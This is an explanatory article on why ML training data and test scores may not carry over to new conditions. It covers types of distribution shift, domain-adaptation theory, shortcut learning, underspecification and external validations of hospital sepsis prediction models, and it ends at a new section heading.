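# Why training data may stop being adequate when an AI system enters a new phase or environment

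## What makes training data adequate, and what counts as moving a model?

In machine learning, engineers supply examples and a training program works out the software's behaviour from them. When one part of a larger system is made this way, that part is called a machine-learning component, or ML component. Examples are the part of a braking system that finds pedestrians in camera images and the part of a hospital's software that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. Engineers train and test the component on data from one set of conditions. Its owners then use it at another site, in a later year, on a cheaper processor or with a slower sensor, or they start to act on output that they had previously only recorded. The component's files may not have changed since it passed its tests. Whether the old data still support it depends on how engineers used those data to make it.

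### Examples in place of rules

In supervised learning, the most familiar form of machine learning, each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with the correct answer, such as "person ahead", which a human annotator has usually attached. The model is a long formula with adjustable numbers, often millions of them. A loss function measures how far the model's answers are from the correct ones, and the training program repeatedly adjusts the numbers to reduce that error. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides the work into four stages: engineers collect and label the data, train the model, verify it on a separate data set, and install it in the system. Verification is meant to show that the model generalises, meaning that it performs well on inputs that were absent from training. If the model fails, engineers collect more data or train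 it further.

*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) describes an automated braking system in which a trained detector finds pedestrians and a controller, written as ordinary fixed logic, brakes when one is too close. An inspector can read the controller's rule and object that the distance is too short. The detector has no written description of what a person looks like, and the closest thing to a statement of what it must do is its set of labelled images. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network of safety engineers, says in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* that training data encode the requirements only implicitly, so nobody can review the requirements directly. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that the system can therefore behave wrongly even when the code is correct.

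The labels are as much a part of this unwritten specification as the pictures. Ashmore and colleagues ask whether a person walking astride a bicycle should be labelled a pedestrian or a cyclist. Whatever the annotators decide becomes the requirement, possibly without anyone having chosen it as one. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) finds that data requirements usually address size, balance and completeness but often overlook annotation. The test data matter too, because they determine what counts as a pass. If neither the training data nor the test data contain snow, there is in effect no requirement about snow for the component to fail in testing.

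Engineers can try to write the specification afterwards, as in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), which uses a perception contract. For each state of the vehicle, the contract gives a set of outputs that must include the real component's output throughout a stated range of environments. Engineers can use the contract to prove properties of the whole system, such as that a car stays in its lane. But the component is too complex for strict verification, so they check that it keeps to the contract by comparing the contract with recorded inputs and outputs. If those recordings were all made in daylight, they don't support the contract at night. Specifying in advance what the training data should contain is no easier, and *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) still describes it as an open challenge.

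### Adequate for what?

In an invented example, a construction firm wants a camera-based obstacle detector for a site vehicle that travels at 5 metres per second. Its engineers collect 20,000 images by driving the vehicle in daylight between June and August. Trial staff step into its path on purpose, so half of the images contain an obstacle. The engineers train a model on 16,000 images and hold back 4,000, picked at random, for the test. On a workstation, the model finds 1,960 of the 2,000 obstacles in the test images (98%) and raises a false alarm on 40 of the 2,000 clear images (2%).

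Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, argue that data should be judged by their adequacy for a particular purpose. In their example, a meteorologist adds up a year of weekly rain-gauge readings and gets a total within 8% of the true rainfall. Her records are adequate if she needs the figure to within 10%, but the same records are inadequate if she needs it to within 5%. If she also has wind-speed records and a reliable equation for the rain that a gauge loses to wind, she may be able to correct the readings and reach 5%. Adequacy, on their account, is a relation that holds jointly between the data, what the data are about, the user, the method and the circumstances.

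Whether training data are adequate for an ML component depends on the data and four other things: the task, the operating domain (the conditions in which the system is meant to work, and how often each occurs), the equipment, and how people or machines use the output. Safety guidance such as the University of York's *Sufficiency of training data* calls for data "sufficiently representative" of the operating environment and scenarios, which covers the domain most directly. The use of the output is easier to forget. Suppose the firm accepts that at most one obstacle in 200 may go unnoticed. The detector misses 2% of obstacles, but a driver on board spots nine in ten of those, so only 0.2%, or one in 500, go unnoticed. The summer data are therefore adequate for summer work with a driver. Without the driver, one obstacle in 50 goes unnoticed, so the same images are no longer adequate, even on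 the same site and in the same weather.

Adequacy depends on more than how closely the data resemble the domain. Ashmore and colleagues note that a data set of only German road signs is irrelevant to a system for British roads. But the Safety Critical Systems Club suggests that a system that reads British signs might become more robust if it were also trained on signs from continental Europe and the rest of the world.

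Some failures have little to do with the data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for a car built for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the operating domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the handful of training images that show it are too few. A third sign may be well represented in the data and still go unlearned, because the engineers chose the training settings with the best overall score at the expense of that sign. More data would help with the rare sign but might not help with the unlearned one.

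Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses a case from microbiome research to argue that judging data by purpose can fail as a tool of evaluation when the people who generate the data are not the people who use them. The same problem arises with the site vehicle, because the summer team could not have judged its images against a winter job that nobody had mentioned. The difficulty seems to concern who can make the judgment, not whether adequacy depends on purpose. Whoever plans the winter job therefore has to assess the images afresh, and needs to know how the summer team took and labelled them.

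### Three kinds of shift

The distribution of a data set is which inputs and correct answers occur in it, and how often. For an input x and its correct answer y, the distribution is the joint probability P(x, y). Distribution shift means that P(x, y) in operation differs from P(x, y) in training. Since P(x, y) equals P(x) times P(y|x), and also P(y) times P(x|y), the difference can come from a change in any of these factors. Shifts are usually sorted into three kinds, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same three to large general-purpose models.

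In covariate shift, the kind or frequency of inputs, P(x), changes, while the correct answer for a given input, P(y|x), stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then works at night, which is the obstacle detector's situation in winter. A person in a dark image is still a person, but the detector may miss him because training fitted its parameters to bright images and did not constrain its answers on dark ones.

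Label shift is a change in how common each answer is, P(y), while the distribution of inputs for each answer, P(x|y), stays the same. It happens to the site vehicle when trial staff stop stepping in front of it. In ordinary work, perhaps one image in 100 contains an obstacle. If the light and scenery stay the same, the detector still finds 98% of obstacles and raises a false alarm on 2% of clear images. Out of 10,000 images, it now finds 98 of the 100 obstacles and gives 198 false alarms. Only about one alarm in three is real, compared with 49 in 50 in the test, so anyone who brakes at every alarm will usually brake unnecessarily, even though the detector's error rates have not changed.

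Concept shift is a change in the correct answer for a given input, P(y|x). During the trials, annotators marked a person standing behind barrier tape as "clear". For work without a driver, the site manager decides that anyone within ten metres counts as an obstacle, even behind tape, so the correct label for the same image is now "obstacle".

Authors define these terms differently. Hodge and colleagues count the arrival of an entirely new class of object as label shift, which usually means only that the frequencies of existing answers change. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, add a fourth kind of shift, in which the answers stay as common as before but look different in the data, as when a new scanner changes how the same disease appears. The winter night could fit this fourth kind as well as covariate shift.

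They also observe that in healthcare, several types of shift occur together more often than one occurs alone, and that identifying the statistical type does not determine the fix. In their fictional example, a sepsis model works at the hospital that developed it but fails at another. Investigators see that the inputs differ and try importance weighting, a standard correction for covariate shift that gives some training examples more weight so that the training data resembles the new site's data. This hardly helps, because the two hospitals use different monitors that give different readings for the same patient. The right fix is to calibrate the measurements.

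A difference in statistics is therefore an unreliable guide to a difference in meaning. The Safety Critical Systems Club gives an extreme example, in which the sign of every value is flipped in data spread symmetrically around zero. Because each value was exactly as common as its negative, the flipped data have the same average, spread and histogram. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) compares batches of data using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The distance between the original and flipped data is exactly 0.

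Suppose the obstacle detector also uses the steering angle, with left turns positive, to work out which part of the picture the vehicle is about to enter. A mechanic then fits a replacement sensor that records right turns as positive. Left and right turns balance over a day, so the recorded angles look the same as before, but the detector focuses on the wrong side of the picture at every bend. The fault can be found only by comparing the angles with something else, such as how the picture moves.

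Some statistical differences are harmless. Half of the trial images showed obstacles by design, so the engineers should expect them to differ from ordinary work. The Safety Critical Systems Club cites cases in which training and test data differed measurably with no discernible effect on performance. The meaning of a category can also change through an official redefinition. Butler and colleagues give the example of sepsis, whose definition changed from inflammatory markers to signs of organ dysfunction, which altered who counted as a case without any change in the patients.

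### What counts as a move

In December the firm starts running the detector at night on a small onboard computer. The computer stores each of the model's numbers in 8 bits instead of the 32 used on the workstation, a change called quantisation. At first a driver rides along and can overrule the detector. Some weeks later, the driver stops riding along. The three columns below show three phases of operation, which are periods that differ in conditions, equipment or degree of reliance on the model.

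| | Summer trials | Winter nights, driver on board | Winter nights, no driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Report people and objects in the path; people behind tape count as clear | Unchanged | Anyone within ten metres now counts as an obstacle |
| Operating domain | Daylight, June to August; obstacle in half of the images | Darkness, floodlights, rain and snow; obstacle in about one image in 100 | Unchanged at first |
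| Equipment | Workstation, 32-bit numbers, answer after 40 milliseconds | Onboard computer, 8-bit numbers, answer after 200 milliseconds | Unchanged |
| Use of the output | Engineers record it and nobody acts on it | It triggers the brake; the driver can brake too, or cancel a false alarm | It triggers the brake and nobody can correct it |

At 5 metres per second the vehicle covers 20 centimetres before the workstation's answer arrives, and a full metre before the onboard computer's.

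Some of these entries are changes to the system and others are changes to its surroundings. Ashmore and colleagues treat a crack in a camera lens as a state of the system and a fly on the lens as an effect of the environment. Hodge and colleagues likewise list system faults separately from environmental changes. Their system faults include a worn sensor mounting and a software module that works in Celsius where the rest of the system expects Fahrenheit, and their environmental changes include more fog than the designers allowed for. The distinction matters in practice because the firm chose the onboard computer and could go back to a bigger one, but it has no control over the winter. The driver counts as part of the system because the driver caught what the detector missed.

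Some changes don't fit either description well. Hodge and colleagues point out that a cleaning robot and a medical delivery robot may use the same hospital corridors and still encounter different distributions, because their tasks differ.

But which side of the line a change falls on makes little difference to whether the old evidence still applies. The 98% was a measurement of one model on summer images, on a workstation, with nobody acting on the answers. Hodge and colleagues hold that safety claims are conditional on the system's operating context, which they define by the descriptions of the system and its environment. Here, moving a model means any change to either. A new camera bracket that tilts the view by a few degrees counts, even if the vehicle never leaves the yard.

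## Why does a good test score not carry over to new conditions?

The firm tested its obstacle detector on 4,000 summer images and divided the number of mistakes by 4,000. The result estimates how often the detector would be wrong on more images of the same kind. Whether the estimate also holds on winter nights depends on which images the average includes and on what the model learned to achieve that error rate.

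### A test score is an average over one distribution

Statisticians call a model's expected error its risk. Let f be the model, x an input and y its correct answer, and let the loss be 1 if f(x) is wrong and 0 if it is right. Under a distribution P, the risk is

R(P) = Σ P(x, y) × loss(f(x), y),

where the sum runs over every possible pair of input and answer. Each mistake counts in proportion to how often its input occurs. If the test images are a random sample from P, their average loss approaches R(P) as the sample grows. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe such a test as a contract about the model's average performance on future data from the training distribution. Under a different distribution Q, the same mistakes have different weights, and there may be mistakes on inputs that never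 occurred under P. The test does not estimate R(Q).

A bigger test under the same conditions doesn't show how the system will perform under new ones. If the system misses 40 of 2,000 obstacles in summer images, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 1.4% to 2.6%. Testing on a hundred times as many summer images would make the interval ten times narrower, but it would still cover only the miss rate in summer. Ben-David (2012) points out in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* that most guarantees in statistical learning assume that the environment stays the same throughout.

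The mix of conditions can change the score by itself. Suppose the firm trains a second version of the detector on images that include night rain as well as clear daylight. This version misses 1% of obstacles in clear daylight and 10% in night rain. If 95% of the obstacles in the test appear in daylight and 5% in night rain, the miss rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%.

In winter the vehicle works more at night, and the mix becomes 60/40:

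0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 10% = 4.6%.

The miss rate has more than tripled, though no new kind of input has appeared and the detector is as good in each condition as it was before. If the driver catches nine in ten of the misses in night rain as well as in daylight, 0.46% of obstacles go unnoticed, just inside the firm's limit of one in 200. If the driver sees less well in night rain and catches only eight in ten of the misses there, the share rises to 0.86%, which is over the limit.

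This case is easy because the firm has measurements for both conditions and can redo the calculation. The original detector learned only from summer daylight, so the firm has no figure for night rain to include in the calculation.

### A bound on the error in a new domain

Domain adaptation is the study of models that learn in one domain and work in another. A domain here means a distribution of inputs together with a rule that gives the correct answers. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove an upper limit on the error of a model h in the new domain. Apart from a correction for estimating the distance from a finite sample, it is

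error of h in the new domain ≤ error of h in the old domain + ½d + λ.

The error in the old domain, or source error, is what an ordinary test estimates.

The distance d between the two input distributions counts only differences that could matter to models of the type in use. Two models that the training program could have produced may disagree more often on new inputs than on old ones, or less often. The distance d is twice the largest such difference in disagreement rate for any pair of models. Engineers can estimate d from unlabelled images because measuring disagreement does not require the correct answers.

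The last term, λ, is the best joint error, which is the smallest sum of errors in the two domains achieved by any single model that the training program could have produced.

The proof can be followed with example numbers. The original detector was wrong on 80 of the 4,000 summer images, or 2%. Suppose the best joint model would be wrong on 1% of summer images and 3% of winter images, so that λ is 4%, and that ½d is 5 percentage points. Whenever the detector and the best joint model disagree, one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 3% of summer images. They can disagree at most 5 points more often on winter images, which makes 8%. Since the best joint model is wrong on 3% of winter images, the detector is wrong on at most 11% of them, which is the sum of its summer error (2%), ½d (5%) and λ (4%).

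The 11% is a ceiling, and the true figure could be much lower. But even a low ceiling might not reassure the firm, because it applies to all images together. If one image in 100 contains an obstacle, a detector that misses every obstacle and never raises a false alarm has an error of 1%.

Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon reviews, which a model had to classify as positive or negative. Clothing reviews were the new domain, and reviews of other products, such as books and electronics, were the training data. To estimate the distance between the two groups of reviews, they trained a simple classifier to tell them apart. The more accurate it was, the larger the estimated distance. Models trained on product types further from clothing made more errors on clothing reviews, as the theory predicts. But for books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above ½, so the bound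 on the error was too, and random guessing would already give an error of ½. Their estimate also tends to be too low, which the theorem does not allow for, and calculating the distance exactly is intractable for this type of model. The bound is therefore more useful for showing what the error depends on than for guaranteeing a particular error rate.

### Why nobody can measure the last term in advance

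To calculate λ, the firm would need the best joint model's error on winter images, which it can't measure without labels. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough labelled data from the new domain to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt an old model. In the review experiment, they treated λ as negligible. This assumption was reasonable, since people praise a shirt and a novel in much the same words, but the researchers could not confirm it from the unlabelled reviews.

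The barrier tape on the building site shows how such a judgment can fail. Suppose people behind tape appear in 4% of images both before and after the site manager changes the rule, and nothing else changes. The pictures are the same, so d is zero. But a model gives only one answer to each picture of a person behind tape, and that answer is wrong under either the old rule or the new one. λ is therefore at least 4%, and comparing the pictures would not reveal this. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) makes the general point that adaptation may fail even when the divergence between the inputs is zero.

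*On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) shows how to replace λ in the bound with a cross-domain error, the error of one domain's labelling rule measured against the other's. This avoids the search for a best joint model, but the cross-domain error still depends on the new domain's correct answers.

Engineers also can't simply reduce d, the part they can measure. A common way to reduce it is to train a network to turn inputs from both domains into similar internal features. But *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites evidence that one such method, the domain-adversarial neural network, had a much higher best joint error on its learned features than an ordinary pretrained network. Making the features of winter images resemble those of summer images may discard the details that distinguish a person from a pile of sacks.

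### What no algorithm can guarantee

A cleverer algorithm might seem able to get round these terms by making better use of the unlabelled images. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove that none can do so in general. They consider an algorithm that receives labelled examples from the old domain and unlabelled examples from the new one, and they examine three assumptions:

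- The inputs in the two domains are similar, so d is small.
- Some model of the type in use does well in both domains, so λ is small.
- The correct answer for any given input stays the same, which is covariate shift.

The bound implies that a small d and a small λ together are enough. Covariate shift with only a small d or only a small λ is not enough, and adding more data of the same two kinds does not change this.

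The argument for covariate shift with a small d uses inputs that are numbers between 0 and 1. The old inputs are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on, and the correct answer for all of them is "clear". The new inputs are 0.00, 0.02, 0.04 and so on. The two sets interleave so finely that d is tiny for models that divide the line at a single point. No number belongs to both sets, so the covariate shift assumption holds whatever the new answers are. The algorithm would receive the same data whether the new answers were all "clear" or all "obstacle". Its model gets wrong in one case every new input it gets right in the other. The two error rates therefore add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more.

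Photographs are in much the same position as this example, even though the example looks contrived. Two photographs almost never match pixel for pixel, so almost any labelling of new photographs is consistent with the rule "same input, same answer". Ben-David and colleagues make this point about any task with far more possible inputs than examples. Engineers usually have a stronger assumption in mind, that similar inputs have the same answer, but then they have to say which inputs count as similar.

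Under covariate shift with a small λ but a large d, it is hard to choose the right model. A model that works in both summer and winter may exist, but so may others that give the same outputs on every summer image and fail at night, so the summer labels can't be used to distinguish them. The unlabelled winter images show what the inputs look like, but not which model is right about them. Importance weighting, the correction that hardly helped the sepsis model, can greatly reduce or greatly increase the error, and the available data may not show which.

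These are worst-case results for tasks with two possible answers and no labels from the new domain. They rule out a guarantee that rests on covariate shift and only one of the other two assumptions. Every algorithm fails on some problem, but that problem may be unusual, and the same paper observes that domain adaptation clearly works in practice. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, find that the total amount of data needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the domains are related. They also find that in some settings most of that data can be unlabelled examples from the new domain, which are often much cheaper to collect.

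### Cues that predict the answer only in the training data

Training keeps whatever reduces the error on the training examples. In summer daylight, a person in the vehicle's path usually casts a shadow, so a detector can find many people by finding their shadows. The test images come from the same drives and contain the same shadows, so the test score is high. In rain at night, there may be no clear shadow, so the detector may miss the person. Researchers use the term "shortcut learning" for a model's reliance on a cue that happened to predict the answer in the training data.

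Sometimes a shortcut is the best way to pass the test. D'Amour and colleagues cite a model for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgment, which may have been based partly on information not in the picture. A model that ignored the ink would have scored worse. But the ink would be missing when the model was used to help make a diagnosis.

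In other cases a model could do equally well without the shortcut. The same researchers tested this with BERT, a language model that engineers first train on general text and then train further, or fine-tune, for a particular task. They trained five copies from different random starting points and fine-tuned each one 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are, which gave 100 models. All the models did about equally well on the ordinary test, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their ratings and people's.

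The researchers then had each model rate how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. Without a gender shortcut, the two ratings should be equal on average. The correlation between the difference in ratings and the percentage of women in each profession in the United States was about 0.3 for some models and 0.7 for others. In a second task, the models had to work out whom a pronoun referred to in sentences that could be resolved without considering gender. Their accuracy on the ordinary test ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but the correlation with employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

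So the ordinary tests revealed little about how much a model relied on gender. The correlations show that the models' ratings followed a stereotype, but they don't measure how many mistakes this would cause in use.

More recent work suggests that the cues that help most in training may also be the least durable. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) compared many types of neural network on three date-stamped collections: American school portraits from 1905 to 2013, Amazon reviews and scientific abstracts. They trained each network on everything up to a certain date and tested it on earlier and later periods. Networks that picked out small, highly informative details were the most accurate on data from the training period but lost accuracy fastest afterwards. Networks that used fixed general features learned from large outside collections started lower but declined more gradually.

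One such detail is hairstyle, which may help a model tell young men from young women in portraits from one decade and mislead it in another. The explanation based on such details is less certain than the decline itself, since it rests partly on maps of which pixels most affected the networks' answers. A faster decline also doesn't mean that the more accurate network ends up worse, because it starts with a higher score.

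### Equal scores, different models

The 100 BERT models came from the same data and procedure, so only chance can explain why they relied on gender to such different degrees. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on the ordinary test but behave differently elsewhere. Which of these models the engineers get can depend on the random seed, a number that sets the model's starting values and other arbitrary details of training.

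A model that fits early data well may still be wrong about what comes later, as a simple model of an epidemic shows. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. This difference can be estimated from early case counts, but β and D can't be estimated separately. If β is 0.2 per day and D is 10 days, the growth rate is 0.1 per day. If β is 0.6 per day and D is 2 days, it is also 0.1. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but about 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first, and only about 1.5% in the second.

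The researchers looked for the same effect in image recognition by training 50 copies of a standard network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection. They tested every copy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on artificially damaged versions of them, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, in percentage points.

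| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies differ more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Their scores on ordinary images did not help predict which copies would do better on the damaged images, as the confidence intervals for the correlations between the two all included zero. But the differences between copies are small compared with the fall in the average score, which is 56 points for pixelated images. Underspecification therefore explains why engineers can't tell which copy will do best, but not most of the loss, which all the copies share.

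The effect also appears when equipment changes. The researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data. Performance varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test, and the smaller number of images could not fully explain the difference. Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for all four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed on the new one.

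So if the construction firm retrained the detector on the same summer images, the new detector could also score 98% but make the vehicle behave differently at night. A winter of safe driving with the old detector would therefore be weaker evidence about the new one than their equal scores suggest.

### What does carry over

A test score is still some guide to performance elsewhere. BiT beats ResNet-50 on every row of the table, and D'Amour and colleagues cite earlier studies in which larger models with more training data improved on both ordinary tests and many tests of robustness. The score is therefore more useful for choosing between very different models than between copies of the same one. But a better model can still be far from good enough, and the firm cannot learn from a ranking how many obstacles its vehicle will miss.

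*An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains that the size of the error can be guaranteed only by restricting how the two domains differ. The simplest restriction is that only the mix of conditions changes. If the images taken in clear daylight and those taken in night rain are each of the same kind as before, the miss rates of 1% and 10% still apply. The firm can then calculate the overall miss rate for any mix of the two conditions, and it knows that this rate can't exceed 10%.

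Even then, the old test may have included too few examples of the conditions that are now common. If 5% of its 2,000 obstacles appeared in night rain, that is only 100 obstacles. If the system missed ten of them, its true miss rate in night rain could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. When night rain accounts for 40% of obstacles, the overall miss rate could therefore be anywhere from about 2.6% to 7.8%, even if the daylight rate is exactly 1%.

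A broader guarantee applies under covariate shift, provided that the old data cover the new conditions. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes a bound on how much worse a model trained on reweighted old examples can be than the best model for the new domain. The bound depends on the number of old examples, the complexity of the model and the Rényi divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions. This divergence becomes very large if inputs common in the new domain were rare in the old one, and infinite if they never occurred there. The bound could therefore support a claim about the second version of the detector, whose training data include night rain, but not about the original.

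Small changes may also do little harm even without a formal guarantee. In *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, Sikar and Garcez (2024) trained a network to steer a simulated car. They then brightened or darkened recorded images of the track by shifting every pixel value by the same amount, on a scale from 0 to 255. The network still steered acceptably when they added 40, was borderline at 80, and clearly failed to follow the track at 120. They place the limit of safe use between 40 and 80, and at about the same distance in the other direction for darker images. This limit applies to one network, one simulated setting and one kind of change, and they could find it only because they knew the correct steering angle for every altered image.

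## How much accuracy is lost with a new place, population or sensor?

Sikar and Garcez could brighten an image by a chosen amount without changing anything else, but when a hospital buys a finished model, the patients, staff, laboratory and record-keeping all change at once. External validation means testing a model somewhere other than where it was built. Some of the best-documented cases concern sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs early treatment.

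### A sepsis model at other hospitals

Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, released its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

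A team at the University of Michigan tested the model on the records of 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 stays in the university's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. Their 2021 paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, reports an AUROC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

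The definition of sepsis changed along with the hospital. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh explains that Epic had identified cases from billing records and dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. His team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had stepped in. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition. Part of the fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 is therefore closer to concept shift than to covariate shift, because the researchers changed what counted as a correct answer.

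The definition of sepsis alone can change a model's measured accuracy. In a later study, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of Epic's model silently at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in New England. They compared its scores for 198,494 hospital visits with three standard definitions of sepsis. For the same scores and patients, the AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition.

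To isolate the effect of place, researchers have to use the same definition of sepsis at several hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) did this at four American health systems, where the original model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72 at nine hospitals in a single network.

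Much of this variation may come from the mix of patients. In the nine-hospital network, the AUROC was lowest (0.54 and 0.56) at the two hospitals where 12% of patients had sepsis, and highest (0.72 at both) at the two where fewer than 5% did. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to predict in complex, already very sick patients. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, the AUROC also varied with the patients included. It was 0.89 for all visits but, under the same definition, only 0.75 among people who came through the emergency department and stayed in hospital. About two-thirds of all visits were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and few of those patients looked like sepsis cases. A hospital with fewer such visits would get a lower AUROC from the same model.

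### The successor, after local tuning

Epic released the second version in 2022. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at the same four health systems, and its AUROC was higher than the original model's at all four.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
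| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Epic's own figures for this version were 0.83 to 0.86, so the four systems lost no accuracy on average. But each of them had first fine-tuned the model on its own past patients, and Wong and colleagues say they can't tell how it would have done without this. The second version is also a different type of model, so we can't credit the tuning with all of the improvement. The researchers also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on the model's scores for them. These patients made up almost a third of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

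The thresholds vary more than the AUROCs do. Emory catches 60% of its cases by flagging everyone who scores 37 or more. Michigan has to lower the threshold to 14 to catch the same share, so it would catch fewer than 60% if it used Emory's. AUROC doesn't show this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. A model can rank patients well at a new hospital and still miss many cases if the staff keep the old threshold.

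### Models that lost little

Patel and colleagues gathered 22 external validations of Epic's prediction tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients. The table compares Epic's reported AUROCs with the pooled results for the five tools that had more than one study. The last column gives the lowest and highest result for any single hospital or patient group.

| What the tool predicts | Epic's figure | Pooled result elsewhere | Lowest to highest |
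|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration (intensive care or death) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Death within a year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointment | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Sepsis, original version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |

The deterioration tool lost almost no accuracy on average. A sixth tool, which predicts death in intensive care, scored 0.89 in its only outside study, compared with Epic's figure of 0.90.

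One possible explanation is that hospitals record the events these two tools predict in much the same way, whereas they disagree about what sepsis is. But a clear outcome isn't enough to prevent a large loss of accuracy. The appointment tool had one of the largest losses, although nobody disputes whether a patient turned up. Attendance may depend more on local conditions such as transport.

The patients seem to matter at least as much. The deterioration tool's lowest result came from a study of 500 people with COVID-19, and the readmission tool's lowest came from a study of 467 people receiving antibiotics by injection or drip outside hospital. The tool for predicting death within a year scored 0.82 in a study of 215,731 older adults but 0.73 and 0.71 in two groups of cancer patients. As with sepsis, ranking people is harder when all of them are seriously ill. These comparisons cover only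 a few studies, so they suggest rather than establish what protects a model's accuracy.

Sepsis Watch, a neural network that Duke University in North Carolina developed from 2014 and 2015 records, kept its performance without retraining when Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) ran it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in Ohio in 2020 and 2021. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* reports AUROCs from 0.906 to 0.960. The baseline is less certain, because the team's preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives 0.882 for the original test at Duke, 0.943 for a test on later patients there, and 0.83 in the discussion. The AUROCs at three of the four departments were slightly below 0.943, but all four were above the other two figures.

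The team included the model's developers and kept their definition of sepsis. The Michigan team had replaced Epic's definition with a stricter one, so the two tests weren't equally hard. The Ohio results also show that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee good performance at a given alert threshold. When the researchers set each department's threshold so that 20% of alerts were right, the model did worst in the department with the highest AUROC, 0.960. It caught 27% of sepsis cases there, compared with 76% at the largest department. Rarer sepsis could produce this result, just as rarer obstacles made most of the site vehicle's alarms false.

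### A different phone camera

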